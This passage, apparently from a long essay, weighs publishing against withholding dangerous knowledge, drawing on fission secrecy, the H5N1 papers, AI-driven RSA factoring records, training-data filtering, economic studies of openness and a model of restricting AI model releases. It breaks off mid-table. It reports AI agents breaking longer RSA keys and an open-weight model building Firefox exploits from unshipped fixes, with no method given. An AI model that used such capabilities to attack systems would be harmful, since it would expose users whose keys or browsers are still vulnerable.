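In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep a dangerous discovery out of the journals. Chemists in Berlin had just split the uranium atom, and Szilard saw that if each split released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might make a bomb possible. In February he asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris not to publish such results. In March, Joliot-Curie's team and two teams in New York, one led by Szilard and the other by Enrico Fermi, all found the extra neutrons. The New York teams delayed their papers. The Paris team published and declined to withhold further results, so the others published too. Within days of a second Paris paper in April, German scientists alerted their government to the military possibilities.

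A later attempt worked better. In 1940, with Europe at war, American physicists and journal editors agreed to hold back papers on fission. The withheld results included Fermi's measurement of how well graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists relied on a mistaken measurement of their own and turned to heavy water, which was much scarcer, though historians disagree about how much this delayed them. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and urged Stalin to start work on a bomb.

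Szilard had judged the danger correctly, but three teams had the result within weeks of one another, and publication by one team was enough to make it public. By 1940 fewer people had the important results, and the war gave them a strong reason to cooperate in withholding them. Even then, secrecy only gained time, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

The dispute over bird flu research in 2011 and 2012 began after the experiments had finished. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had each made a version of the H5N1 virus that spread through the air between ferrets, and had submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 an American advisory board recommended publishing the conclusions without the methods. Supporters of full publication replied that the details would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses.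 Nobody had a working system for giving the details only to people who needed them.

In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The following month the advisory board considered revised versions and reversed its position, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers appeared by the end of June. Influenza researchers had meanwhile agreed to suspend such experiments for 60 days, but the suspension lasted about a year.

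No one is known to have misused either paper. That is mildly reassuring, but years without an attack are weak evidence about an event that might happen once in a century. The case is better evidence about when to review such research. By the time the board met, Fouchier had already described his work at a conference and other scientists had read the drafts. Before the experiments, reviewers could have considered whether to do them at all, or arranged who would receive the results.

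The third case concerns RSA, a widely used method of encryption. It relies on the difference between multiplying two large prime numbers, which computers can do easily, and recovering those primes from the product, which they cannot easily do. Anyone with a calculator can find that 3,233 is 53 times 61, but the task gets harder as the number gets longer. Cryptographers measure that length in bits.

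PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the public record for factoring RSA numbers had been 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits with its AI agent, Devin. On 19 September Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used otherwise idle machines. Weis said that many organisations with data centres full of such processors could now break 1024-bit keys. By the standard formula for the best published method, breaking a 1024-bit key takes roughly 30 times as much work as breaking an 896-bit key.

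Open software made the attack easier, and its developers could hardly have known that AI agents would one day adapt it. But public research on factoring had also given defenders plenty of warning. The American standards agency told government bodies to stop relying on 1024-bit keys for digital signatures after 2013. If researchers had kept their methods secret, a well-funded intelligence agency might still have developed its own, and people using short keys would have had less reason to replace them.

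Some people still use 1024-bit keys more than a decade after the advice to stop, the kind of delay that worries Nielsen. Changing the keys also doesn't protect old secrets. An eavesdropper who recorded messages years ago, when the keys were considered strong enough, may now be able to read some of them. Publishing the new records was probably still right, because it gives everyone else a reason to change their keys sooner.

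### Publishing some things and holding back others

Critics of full openness usually propose selective release, which means publishing most knowledge but delaying, restricting or withholding the most dangerous part. Francis Bacon, one of the first philosophers to describe science as a cooperative enterprise, imagined this in his posthumous story *New Atlantis* (1627). The scientists of its island academy, Salomon's House, meet to decide which discoveries to publish, and swear an oath to conceal the rest. They reveal some of these secrets to the state but not others. Bacon did not explain how they decide or what happens when they make a mistake.

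Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Technology Development*, propose a way to choose. Bostrom had earlier argued for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Sandbrink and colleagues develop this into a principle for governments and research funders, who should look at how technologies affect one another's risks and try to change the order in which they arrive. They identify three kinds of technology to bring forward:

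- safety technologies, which make a risky technology itself less dangerous
- defensive technologies, which protect people from its effects
- substitutes, which provide similar benefits at lower risk

Suppose that researchers would normally discover a method of attack in year 10 and a defence against it in year 15, leaving people exposed for five years. If funders bring the defence forward by two years and a delay holds the attack back by three, both arrive in year 13. By year 15 people have the same knowledge either way, but they avoid the five years of exposure. This makes the proposal attractive for a bequest, because it can protect successors without permanently withholding knowledge from them.

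Differential development is harder to apply when people misjudge a technology. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people. Manufacturers replaced it with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which seemed ideal. Decades later, scientists found that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. In 1987, governments agreed to phase them out. Du Pont, the largest manufacturer, had made this easier by starting to look for alternatives more than ten years earlier. Differential development therefore depends on people continuing to check technologies after labelling them safe.

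In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and colleagues (2023) argue that some future AI models may be too dangerous to release fully, at least at first, and that developers should then pursue the goals of openness in other ways. The last column of the table applies the alternatives they suggest to later generations.

| Purpose of openness | Alternative to full release | What later generations would depend on |
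|---|---|---|
| Outside research on safety | Deeper access for selected researchers, and rewards for finding flaws | Someone continuing to run the model and admit critics |
| Wider benefits and faster progress | Shared profits, and funding or computing power for useful projects | Someone continuing to pay |
| Wider control | Public participation in decisions about the model | Institutions that outlast the company |

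These arrangements can give people today much of what they want from open weights, but they are a less reliable bequest than downloaded weights because each one needs an organisation to keep it going. A developer could make the bequest more reliable by depositing the model and a full description of its training with an independent archive, which would release them once the danger had passed.

Another proposal is to publish the model but leave dangerous material out of its training data. The Arc Institute did this with Evo 2, a model trained on the genomes of about 128,000 organisms. Its developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the finished model performed very poorly on viruses that infect humans. Nielsen doesn't consider this a serious safeguard, because the institute also released the weights and training code. Others can use these to train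 the model on the missing data, as the developers themselves warned. Some will have good reasons to do so, since researchers who design gene therapies need to understand such viruses.

Later tests partly support him. *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) found that Evo 2 recovered some of the missing abilities after further training. Results for language models are more encouraging. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts about biological threats from a model's training data and then tried to teach it the subject. The filtering withstood this training much longer than safeguards added at the end of training, and it did not make the model worse at unrelated tasks. But the model could still use dangerous information supplied with a question.

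Filtering seems to work less well for computer security. Moonshot filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, but the model was still good at exploiting real flaws. The likely reason is that finding a flaw in a program requires much the same skill as writing a good one, whereas many facts about a particular pathogen cannot be worked out from general knowledge. This fits Nielsen's view of deep understanding, since a model that understands a subject well enough may not need the particular facts that developers filter out.

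### Who can tell which knowledge is dangerous

Every form of selective release requires somebody to recognise dangerous knowledge, and experts have often failed to do so. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected an explosion equivalent to 6 million tonnes of TNT and got 15 million, because a form of lithium they had thought inert took part in the reaction. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Early twentieth-century physics looked almost entirely beneficial for decades before anyone thought of a nuclear weapon.

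Deutsch's point about prediction also applies to censors. A committee in 1900 could not have known that research on uranium would lead to nuclear power or to a bomb. To suppress all research that might turn out to be dangerous, it would have had to suppress most of physics.

Experts are better at foreseeing how a result could be used when it is close to application. Szilard recognised the importance of the extra neutrons before anyone had measured them, and the advisory board saw at once why the bird flu papers were sensitive, though its members disagreed about what to do. Selective release is therefore most practical for specific instructions, data and working tools, and least practical for general theories. AI developers can test a finished model's abilities before releasing its weights, but the effects of a new training method depend on what people later build with it, so reviewers will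 usually have better grounds for withholding a particular model than the technique behind it.

Mirror life is a rare case in which scientists recognised a danger years before anyone could create it. Some biologists had been working towards bacteria made of molecules that are mirror images of the natural ones. Many of them then concluded that such organisms might evade the defences of humans, animals and plants. As Nielsen recounts in *ASI existential risk*, they explained the danger in *Science* and publicly gave up the work. They published the warning because other laboratories needed to know why they should stop. Stopping was probably easier because the researchers themselves best understood the danger and no industry yet depended on their work.

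AI developers are in a different position because their income may depend on what they decide. Nielsen also doubts that everyone would accept the same boundary between safe and dangerous truths. Armed forces are unlikely to accept models that withhold useful information from them, and many open-source groups object to such limits on principle. A public body would have less of a commercial interest, but it would be biased toward secrecy, because its members would be blamed if a method they approved caused a disaster, while few people would learn of a cure missed because a paper stayed secret.

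Publishing a harmful method is also harder to correct than withholding a useful one. Nobody can withdraw a method that has spread, but a committee can publish a withheld one later and may learn more about the danger while it waits. Economists call the value of waiting to learn more "quasi-option value". But later publication cannot help people who died in the meantime for lack of the knowledge, and it is possible only if someone has kept a usable copy and still has a reason to look at it. Salomon's House, for example, would have needed a good archive and a rule that its members reconsider their secrets every few years.

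## How much open access adds to the knowledge successors inherit

A committee that holds back a discovery deprives later generations of whatever people would have built on it in the meantime. The size of that loss depends partly on how much of what they inherit is knowledge rather than land, buildings and machines. It also depends on how much more people discover when they can freely use earlier findings.

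### Counting knowledge by subtraction

Economists cannot count knowledge as they count factories or hours of work, so they usually estimate it by subtraction, a method called growth accounting. Suppose a country's output grows by 3% a year, its capital by 3% and its hours of work by 1.5%. If capital earns a third of national income and labour two-thirds, the extra capital accounts for one percentage point of the growth (a third of 3%) and the extra labour for another (two-thirds of 1.5%). Economists call the remaining, unexplained point the "residual", or growth in total factor productivity, and attribute much of it to technical progress. When Robert Solow did this calculation for the United States in 1957, the residual made up seven-eighths of the growth in output per hour between 1909 and 1949.

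Weitzman (1997), in *Sustainability and Technical Progress*, worked out what the residual means for later generations. He started with national income after subtracting worn-out capital and used-up natural resources. He then asked what constant level of consumption would be worth as much as the changing consumption the economy can actually deliver. Without technical progress, in his model, that level equals national income. With progress, it is higher by a premium:

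premium = growth of the residual / (return on capital − growth of national income)

Weitzman used 1% for the residual, 5% for the return on capital and 2.5% for growth, which gives a premium of 40%. An economy with an income of 100 could therefore provide the equivalent of a steady 140. Progress adds 1 to income in the first year and slightly more in each later year, and every addition lasts. The formula sums these additions, giving less weight to later ones. By comparison, Weitzman thought that correcting American income for pollution and depleted resources would lower it by only about 2%.

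The premium is sensitive to its inputs, falling to 22% with a 7% return on capital and rising to 67% with a 4% return. Weitzman warned that nobody should feel fully comfortable projecting such rough numbers into an indefinite future. He also assumed that the economy already handles side effects optimally, which leaves out the main worry about dangerous knowledge.

Arrow, Dasgupta and colleagues (2012), in *Sustainability and the measurement of wealth*, measured wealth instead of income. They added up natural resources, buildings, machines and human capital (people's skills), valuing each asset at its "shadow price", the amount one more unit would add to the well-being of present and future people. They defined development as sustainable if wealth per person does not fall. They then treated the residual as growth in one more asset, made up of knowledge and institutions.

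| Country | Yearly growth in wealth per person, 1995–2000, without the residual | Residual | With the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.22% | 1.48% | 1.70% |
| China | 2.92% | 2.71% | 5.63% |
| India | 0.86% | 1.84% | 2.70% |
| Brazil | −0.01% | 0.15% | 0.14% |
| Venezuela | −0.79% | −2.12% | −2.91% |

In the United States the residual again provides about seven-eighths of the total. Without it, wealth per person hardly grew.

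Some knowledge appears elsewhere in these accounts. Human capital made up $60 trillion of the $79 trillion of American wealth that Arrow and colleagues counted for 1995. Unlike a published theorem, it has to be taught again to each generation. They estimated it from years of schooling, with each extra year raising a worker's human capital by about 9%, so their figure doesn't measure what anyone learned. They also tried including health, which they valued at $6.3 million per American, compared with about $0.3 million for everything else. They call their health results suggestive. People live longer partly because of medical research, so some of the knowledge they inherit would count as health.

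### What the residual misses

Venezuela shows why the residual is a poor measure of knowledge. A residual of -2.12% a year from 1995 to 2000 adds up to a fall of about 10%, but Venezuelans did not lose a tenth of their knowledge in those years, since they could still read the same textbooks and journals. More likely, the country was making worse use of its workers and equipment. Weitzman notes that a residual of the kind he uses can even turn negative because a country's export prices fall.

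The residual also misses knowledge that no business uses, such as most of number theory, and it does not distinguish open knowledge from secret knowledge. The secret Lycra process, for example, could raise measured productivity while only Du Pont knew how to use it. The accounts still give good reason to think that successors gain a great deal from something other than extra machines and schooling. Knowledge is probably a large part of that, but the residual does not show exactly how large. Weitzman called the residual's origins "still poorly understood by economists".

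### Whether past discoveries make new ones easier

Economists often describe research with an idea production equation. In a simple version,

new ideas per year = c × R × A^φ

where R is the number of researchers, A is the existing stock of ideas and c is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) expresses how the existing stock affects each researcher. If φ is above zero, past discoveries help, as the microscope helped biologists. If it is below zero, they hinder, perhaps because people have already made the easy discoveries. The effects of doubling the stock while keeping the number of researchers the same are as follows.

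| φ | New ideas per researcher | Percentage growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Double | Stays the same |
| 0.5 | Rise by 41% | Falls by 29% |
| 0 | Stay the same | Halves |
| −1 | Halve | Falls by 75% |

Romer's 1990 model set φ at 1, so a fixed number of researchers could keep the stock of knowledge growing at the same rate forever. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that this does not fit the evidence from a range of industries, products and firms. Research effort had risen substantially, while research productivity, which they define as the growth rate per researcher, had fallen sharply. The density of computer chips kept doubling at a steady pace, but this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

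Earlier chip designs still helped later ones a great deal, though not quite enough to keep growth steady without more researchers. If density doubled 20 times over the period, it rose about a millionfold. To keep the growth rate constant, the number of researchers has to rise in proportion to A^(1−φ), so an 18-fold rise implies a φ of about 0.8. By the end of the period, each researcher was adding nearly 60,000 times as many transistors to a chip as a researcher in the early 1970s.

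Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark for whether ideas are "harder" to find. Percentage growth seems a reasonable benchmark for human welfare, because an extra $1,000 a year matters less to rich people than to poor people. The blog Nintil objects that the chip result depends on which companies are included. Including Intel makes the result look much worse, so some of the decline could come from particular companies getting worse at research. But Bloom and colleagues used an estimate near the middle of the range and found declines everywhere they looked, so Intel can't be the whole explanation.

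One reason for falling productivity may be that researchers have more to learn before they can contribute. In a 2009 paper, the economist Benjamin Jones called this the "burden of knowledge" and found that American inventors were making their first inventions later, specialising more narrowly and working more in teams. Marginal Revolution's *Age and Great Invention* (2011) quotes the summary of his related study of Nobel laureates and great inventors, which found that the average age at which they did their noted work rose by six years over the twentieth century. Later generations produced much less when young, and did not make up for it by producing more after early middle age.

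*Against the burden of knowledge*, a blog post that disputes the theory, still lists larger teams and greater specialisation as evidence for it. But these trends could have other causes, such as expensive equipment that only teams can afford. The burden also doesn't have to grow as fast as the stock of knowledge, because teachers find quicker ways to teach old material. For example, students now learn calculus from a textbook without reading Newton.

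Openness could be valuable even in a field where φ is low or negative. A low φ means that a larger stock of knowledge does little for each researcher overall, but φ combines the help researchers get from knowing earlier results with the difficulty of having fewer easy discoveries left. Secrecy removes the help without restoring the easy discoveries for society as a whole. A second team may find the secret result again, but two teams have then done the work for one discovery.

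### Genes that were free, and genes under contract

It is difficult to measure how much openness helps by comparing open work with closed work. Lawrence found in 2001 that computer-science papers available online received 336% more citations than papers available only in print. Davis and Fromerth found in 2007 that mathematics papers in a free archive received 35% more citations than others. But authors may be more likely to post their best papers, which would attract more citations anyway. Better evidence comes from natural experiments, in which something unrelated to quality makes some knowledge open and leaves similar knowledge closed.

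The race to read the human genome created one such experiment. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990, and from 1996 its laboratories had to post new sequences on an open website within 24 hours. A private company, Celera, joined the race in 1998 and published a draft genome in 2001. Celera could restrict the use of its sequences by contract until the public project had sequenced the same genes. Academics could use the data free of charge for non-commercial research, but anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, even though the genes were due to become free by 2003.

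Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, compared the 1,682 genes that Celera had controlled with other genes sequenced in the same year. By 2009, Celera's genes averaged 1.2 scientific publications, compared with 2.1 for the others. About 3% of Celera's genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. If Celera's genes had matched the others, there would have been about 1,400 more publications and 40 more tests.

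This comparison exaggerates the effect of the contracts, because the public project had given priority to genes of known medical importance. Williams therefore also followed the same genes over time and found that research on them increased once they became free. Williams found no sign that scientists had been saving up papers to publish when the restrictions ended. A further test compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became free in 2002 with the 635 that became free in 2003. Earlier publications on a gene did not predict which year it became free, so the two groups were probably alike in other ways.

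Scientists were soon publishing similar numbers of papers each year on the two groups of genes, but they still knew less about the genes that had become free later. The results were consistent with a permanent one-year lag. From all her tests, Williams concluded that Celera's restrictions had reduced later research and product development by about 20% to 30%.

Some companies probably studied other genes to avoid bargaining with Celera from a weak position. In theory, the restrictions need not have stopped any worthwhile research, because Celera and a company with a good idea for a test would both have gained from a licence. But Celera could not easily judge what a test would cost to develop, and Williams cites evidence that companies in chemicals and pharmaceuticals agree only 23% of licences before the research begins. A company that waits has already spent its money when it bargains, which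 weakens its position.

That last possibility limits what the result shows about science as a whole. If a laboratory turned from one of Celera's genes to an equally promising free one, the comparison would show a loss for the first gene even though little was lost overall. Williams also did not try to judge whether Celera's entry was good for society. After Celera appeared, the public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003, so the prospect of exclusive rights may have made the whole genome available sooner. Williams suggests that a lump-sum payment to Celera in return for free data might have combined the advantages of Celera's entry with those of open access.

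The permanent lag is also less serious for distant successors than it sounds. If a restriction leaves a field one year behind, people in 2100 know what they would otherwise have known in 2099. Most of the loss falls on patients who needed a test during the missing year. A restriction does more lasting damage if it makes people abandon a line of research, or if the knowledge disappears before anyone can use it.

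### Mice that researchers could suddenly afford to use

A second experiment tested whether openness leads to new lines of research. Du Pont controlled patents on two ways of engineering mice: Cre-lox, which lets scientists control how they alter a mouse's genes, and Onco, which makes mice prone to cancer. According to American Economic Association material, researchers needed costly licences and had to report their progress to the company every year. In the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached agreements with Du Pont that removed most of these obstacles. The Cre-lox agreement dates from 1 July 1998, according to slides from the Collège de France. Afterwards academics could get the mice from a non-profit laboratory by filling in a one-page form and paying a small fee.

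Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, examined more than 2,000 articles that each described a new mouse. Agreements to ease access covered about a tenth of the mice, and the rest served as a comparison group. Citations to the articles on the covered mice then rose relative to the rest. Williams reports that an earlier version of the study found a 20% to 40% increase, close to her own result for genes.

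Most of the additional citations came from researchers or institutions that had never cited the article before. The citing papers appeared in a wider range of journals and used many keywords that nobody had previously linked to that mouse. Opening access to Cre-lox mice, which had been especially hard to obtain before the agreements, led mainly to more basic research. Onco mice had been easier to obtain but required separate licences for applications, and the increase after access opened was mainly in applied work.

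This variety matters for successors because nobody knows which line of research they will need. A scientist with a firm plan may be willing to pay for a licence, but someone who only wants to try an odd idea probably won't. Price and paperwork therefore deter the more speculative projects first, and an owner who looks only at existing customers will not notice these losses.

Openness can encourage people to make discoveries, although the usual argument for exclusive rights is that it discourages them. Murray and colleagues show this with a simple model. Suppose an idea has to pass through two stages of research, each with a 50% chance of success, and is worth 100 if both succeed. Once the first stage has succeeded, the second has an expected value of 50. With secrecy, there is a 40% chance that a suitable researcher will take up the second stage, so the first stage is worth 10 before wages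 (0.5 × 0.4 × 50). With openness, the second researcher captures 10 of the 50, but the chance of finding a suitable researcher rises to 70%, so the first stage is worth 14 (0.5 × 0.7 × 40). If the chance rose only to 45%, the first stage would be worth 9, and openness would discourage the original research.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, published version, 2016) found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This is good evidence against the incentive argument as it applies to academics, who gain reputation when others use their mice. It is weaker evidence about companies such as Du Pont, which had acquired their rights to the underlying techniques before the rules changed. The study can't show how much a firm would invest if it expected to lose control of its next technique.

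The agreements also fell well short of full openness, and Du Pont kept its patents. The NIH notices that accompanied Cre-lox mice allowed recipients to use them only for "internal noncommercial research purposes" and excluded some kinds of work. Much of the benefit that Murray and colleagues measured thus came from cheap, predictable access for a defined group, which selective release can also provide.

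### Deposits, a boycott and secret patents

Other studies examine what happens when knowledge moves into a public collection, or when politics or war cuts people off from it. In *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (2011), Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern studied biological resource centres, which store cells and cultures, check that they are correctly labelled, and send samples to any qualified researcher. Scientists usually deposit their most important materials, which would attract more research anyway. Furman and Stern therefore used collections that moved to a major centre years after the original papers were published, for reasons such as a loss of funding at their previous home. After the move, citations to the associated papers rose by at least half compared with similar papers, and the effect increased over time.

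These centres combine access with checking and preservation, so we cannot tell from the increase how much access alone would achieve. The combined effect may be more useful to know for successors, because they cannot use a culture that died in a retired professor's freezer, and a mislabelled culture may be worse than having none.

Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger studied a much larger interruption in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018). The First World War divided scientists into hostile camps, and a boycott of scientists from Germany and its allies continued into the 1920s. Citations to recent foreign work fell. To separate the effect of lost access from the many other ways the war harmed science, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists whose fields had relied on leading research from abroad with those whose fields had relied on it from home.

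The scientists who had relied on foreign work published fewer papers in top journals, produced less research that led to Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large for scientists who had depended on the top 1% of research as for those who had depended on the top 3%. Access to an average paper may therefore matter much less than access to the best ones. This is a problem for selective release, because the most powerful results are often the ones that people consider most dangerous. But the scientists had lost conferences, visits and letters as well as journals, so the effect of one laboratory withholding one paper is probably smaller than the study suggests.

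Daniel Gross studied a case closer to deliberate withholding in his research on American patents. During the Second World War, the patent office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 applications in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. Each order stopped the office from examining the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended.

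Gross found that the orders reduced and delayed later inventions that built on the secret ones, and made it harder to bring products to market. Companies moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and this continued until at least 1960. The orders also seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. A temporary order can thus have effects that last 15 years after it ends, and a committee planning to withhold something for five years should take this into account. However, the government had chosen these fields for their military value, and demand for military technology changed greatly after 1945. Gross compared more and less affected areas of technology to separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of changing demand, but this is harder than comparing two groups of nearly identical genes.

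### How far the evidence reaches to AI

There is less evidence of this kind about AI. AlphaFold's database is the nearest equivalent to the public genome, since it offers free predictions of more than 200 million protein structures. In 2025 Google DeepMind publicised an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental protein structures. However, researchers who adopt a new tool may already be more productive than those who don't. The figure also measures the effect of using AlphaFold, whereas measuring the effect of openness would require comparing a free AlphaFold with one that people had to pay for or could not inspect.

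AlphaFold 3 partly illustrates that difference. DeepMind described the model in *Nature* in May 2024 without releasing its code, and let researchers run a limited number of predictions through a website. In November it released the code and offered academics the weights. That same month, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, a similar model that companies could also use. The restriction delayed some research and led several groups to repeat much of DeepMind's work, but it also led to models that DeepMind does not control. It is hard to say whether science gained or lost, because there is no comparable case in which AlphaFold 3 was open from the start.

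Open-weight language models are even harder to study. Developers choose which models to release, and newer ones replace them within months. Counts of downloads and adapted versions measure how much people use a model, but many of those people would have done similar work with another model. A successor model doesn't prove that publishing the weights helped either, because a developer that trains its own model further would have had the weights anyway.

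A restriction that applies to only some researchers would provide a better test. Meta's licence for its multimodal Llama 3.2 models, for example, excluded people and companies based in the European Union. A study could compare their later work with that of similar researchers elsewhere, as Murray and colleagues compared mice. The comparison would be imperfect because researchers can get around a restriction on files more easily than one on mice.

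The older experiments are still a useful guide to some AI techniques. A free substitute for a secret technique may be coming, as it was for Celera's genes, so secrecy mainly causes delay. Model weights are more like the mice, since most researchers cannot make their own. In both cases, the clearest gain from openness is likely to come from people the owner did not expect. But unlike genes or mice, an open AI system may be able to do the work of scientists. If it can, its release increases R in the idea production equation as well as access to A. None of these studies measured an effect like that.

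### From a few years to several generations

Williams's data end eight years after Celera published its genome, and Gross's end about 15 years after the war. Estimating what openness gives to someone born in 2100 requires extending such results with a model, and the answer depends heavily on φ. Suppose that an open system permanently makes every researcher 25% more productive, and that the number of researchers grows steadily. Under the idea production equation, the stock of ideas eventually becomes 1.25^(1/(1−φ)) times as large as it would otherwise have been. That is about three times as large if φ is 0.8, 25% larger if φ is 0, and only 12% larger if φ is −1.

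Assuming 25% for all research is generous, because the experiments compare particular genes, mice and fields, and some of the scientists drawn to the open ones must have left other work. If the number of researchers grows by 2% a year, a large part of the long-run gain arrives only after several decades, long after the periods these studies cover. A modest effect over eight years could therefore grow into a large one, or fade as people find substitutes.

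None of these studies subtracts the harm that people do with what they learn. A citation counts the same whether the new paper helps to design a vaccine or helps an attacker to evade one. This hardly matters for engineered mice, which few people could use to hurt anyone. But if a technique could cause a disaster, a 30% increase in later research might be a reason either to publish it or to withhold it. Economists have to add the risk of catastrophe to their growth models separately. Williams could estimate that 40 diagnostic tests were missing because a public directory listed the tests that existed, but there is no such directory of attacks that secrecy prevented.

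## Whether withholding a technique keeps the choice open

Withholding a technique leaves the decision to later generations only if nobody else releases or rediscovers it first. Otherwise, withholding it just delays its spread, which may protect people or may mainly hold up those who would have built defences.

### What attackers and defenders gain from a publication

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out the factors that determine whether publishing research does more to help people misuse it or to help them prevent misuse. They wrote after OpenAI delayed releasing the full weights of GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker before telling the public. Shevlane and Dafoe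 doubted that those arguments apply to AI.

A publication doesn't help an attacker who would have discovered the knowledge anyway or got it from other attackers, which Shevlane and Dafoe call "counterfactual possession". It also doesn't help an attacker who cannot understand the paper or cannot supply what it leaves out. The people who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who they are depends on what the laboratory publishes. An insight helps capable groups that had narrowly missed it, code helps people who could not have written it from the paper, and weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

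Defenders, too, need enough people working on the problem, a defence that works, and a way to get it adopted. Shevlane and Dafoe's examples differ greatly on the last two.

| Published knowledge | Is there a good defence? | How easily can it spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Easily, through automatic updates |
| How to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Only giving up master keys | Slowly, because someone has to change the locks in every building |
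| How to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone | Partly, by detecting fake voices or no longer trusting familiar ones | Slowly, because it means monitoring calls or changing habits |
| How to enrich uranium | Hardly any, since a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a better bunker | There is little to spread |

AI often imitates people, so its misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits, which nobody can patch as they would software. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They considered only security, so a paper that reduces it could still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

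Software flaws were their clearest case for disclosure, but that case is now weaker because a patch that takes weeks to reach everyone may no longer be quick enough. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 experiment with the open-weight model GLM 5.3. The model built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

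Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the popular argument that researchers may as well publish because another group soon will. They thought researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If ten laboratories each publish because they expect the other nine to, all ten are right about the others, yet together they could have kept the technique secret. But a laboratory that holds back while the other nine publish protects nobody, so the rule suits governments and groups of laboratories that can reach an agreement. A laboratory acting alone has more reason to consider marginal risk, the risk its release adds beyond that of what is already available.

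### Waiting for an adequate substitute

Commey built a mathematical model of who would still get a capability if a laboratory restricted access to its AI model instead of releasing it. Two groups then look for an "adequate substitute": sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and defenders, the many separate organisations and software maintainers who protect systems. Either group may develop its own model, copy the original by distillation, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a competitor's release, and some may steal the weights.

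Each group's waiting time follows an exponential distribution, so its chance of finding a substitute in the next week is the same however long it has been looking. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ a year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and its chance of finding one within t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Rates from independent routes add, so a group with a rate of 0.5 from its own research and 0.45 from theft has a total rate of 0.95.

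Commey's baseline gives adversaries a rate of 0.95, for an average wait of 1.05 years, and defenders a rate of 0.70, for an average wait of 1.43 years. To compare these waits, Commey adds up the time each group has the capability and gives less weight to later years. With a discount rate of ρ, a moment t years from now has a weight of e^(−ρt). A group that finds a substitute at time T and keeps it has a total of e^(−ρT)/ρ, and averaging over all possible waiting times gives its discounted access:

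A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

With ρ at 0.35, the results are:

- adversaries: 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30) ≈ 2.09
- defenders: 0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05) ≈ 1.90

If the laboratory released the model at once, either group would have discounted access of 1/0.35, or about 2.86. Restriction reduces this by 0.77 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. Because a group's discounted access, A, always rises with the rate at which it finds substitutes, λ, restriction gives adversaries more discounted access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. This is true on average, but at the baseline rates defenders would still find a substitute first about 42% of the time.

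This does not mean the laboratory should release the model. At the baseline rates, 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would have a substitute within a year, so release raises the adversaries' chance of having the capability by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50. If the capability is much more useful for attack than for defence, the adversaries' smaller increase can still do more harm than the defenders' larger one prevents. Commey also includes a third group, opportunists, who would misuse a model they could easily download but would not go to much trouble to find a substitute. Release raises their chance of having the capability from almost zero to 100%, so a restriction may keep them out even if it hardly delays a spy agency.

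In a simplified version of the model, Commey derives how quickly adversaries must be able to find a substitute for release to be better than restriction. Suppose that, if adversaries could never find a substitute, release would cause society a net loss equal to 60% of the harm they would do with the released model. The threshold is then 0.35 × 0.6/0.4, or 0.525 a year, an average wait of 1.9 years. If adversaries would find a substitute sooner than that on average, release is better. If the net loss were more than 100% of that harm, perhaps because there were so many opportunists, restriction would be better however quickly adversaries could find a substitute.

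### Four policies and 2,048 combinations

The full model compares four policies. "Welfare" in the table is discounted benefits minus harms at the baseline, in arbitrary units. The last column shows how often each policy came out best when Commey varied thirteen inputs together across 2,048 combinations.

| Policy | What the laboratory does | Baseline welfare | Share of combinations where it is best |
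|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes the weights at once, with safeguards that skilled users can remove | −1.112 | 43.6% |
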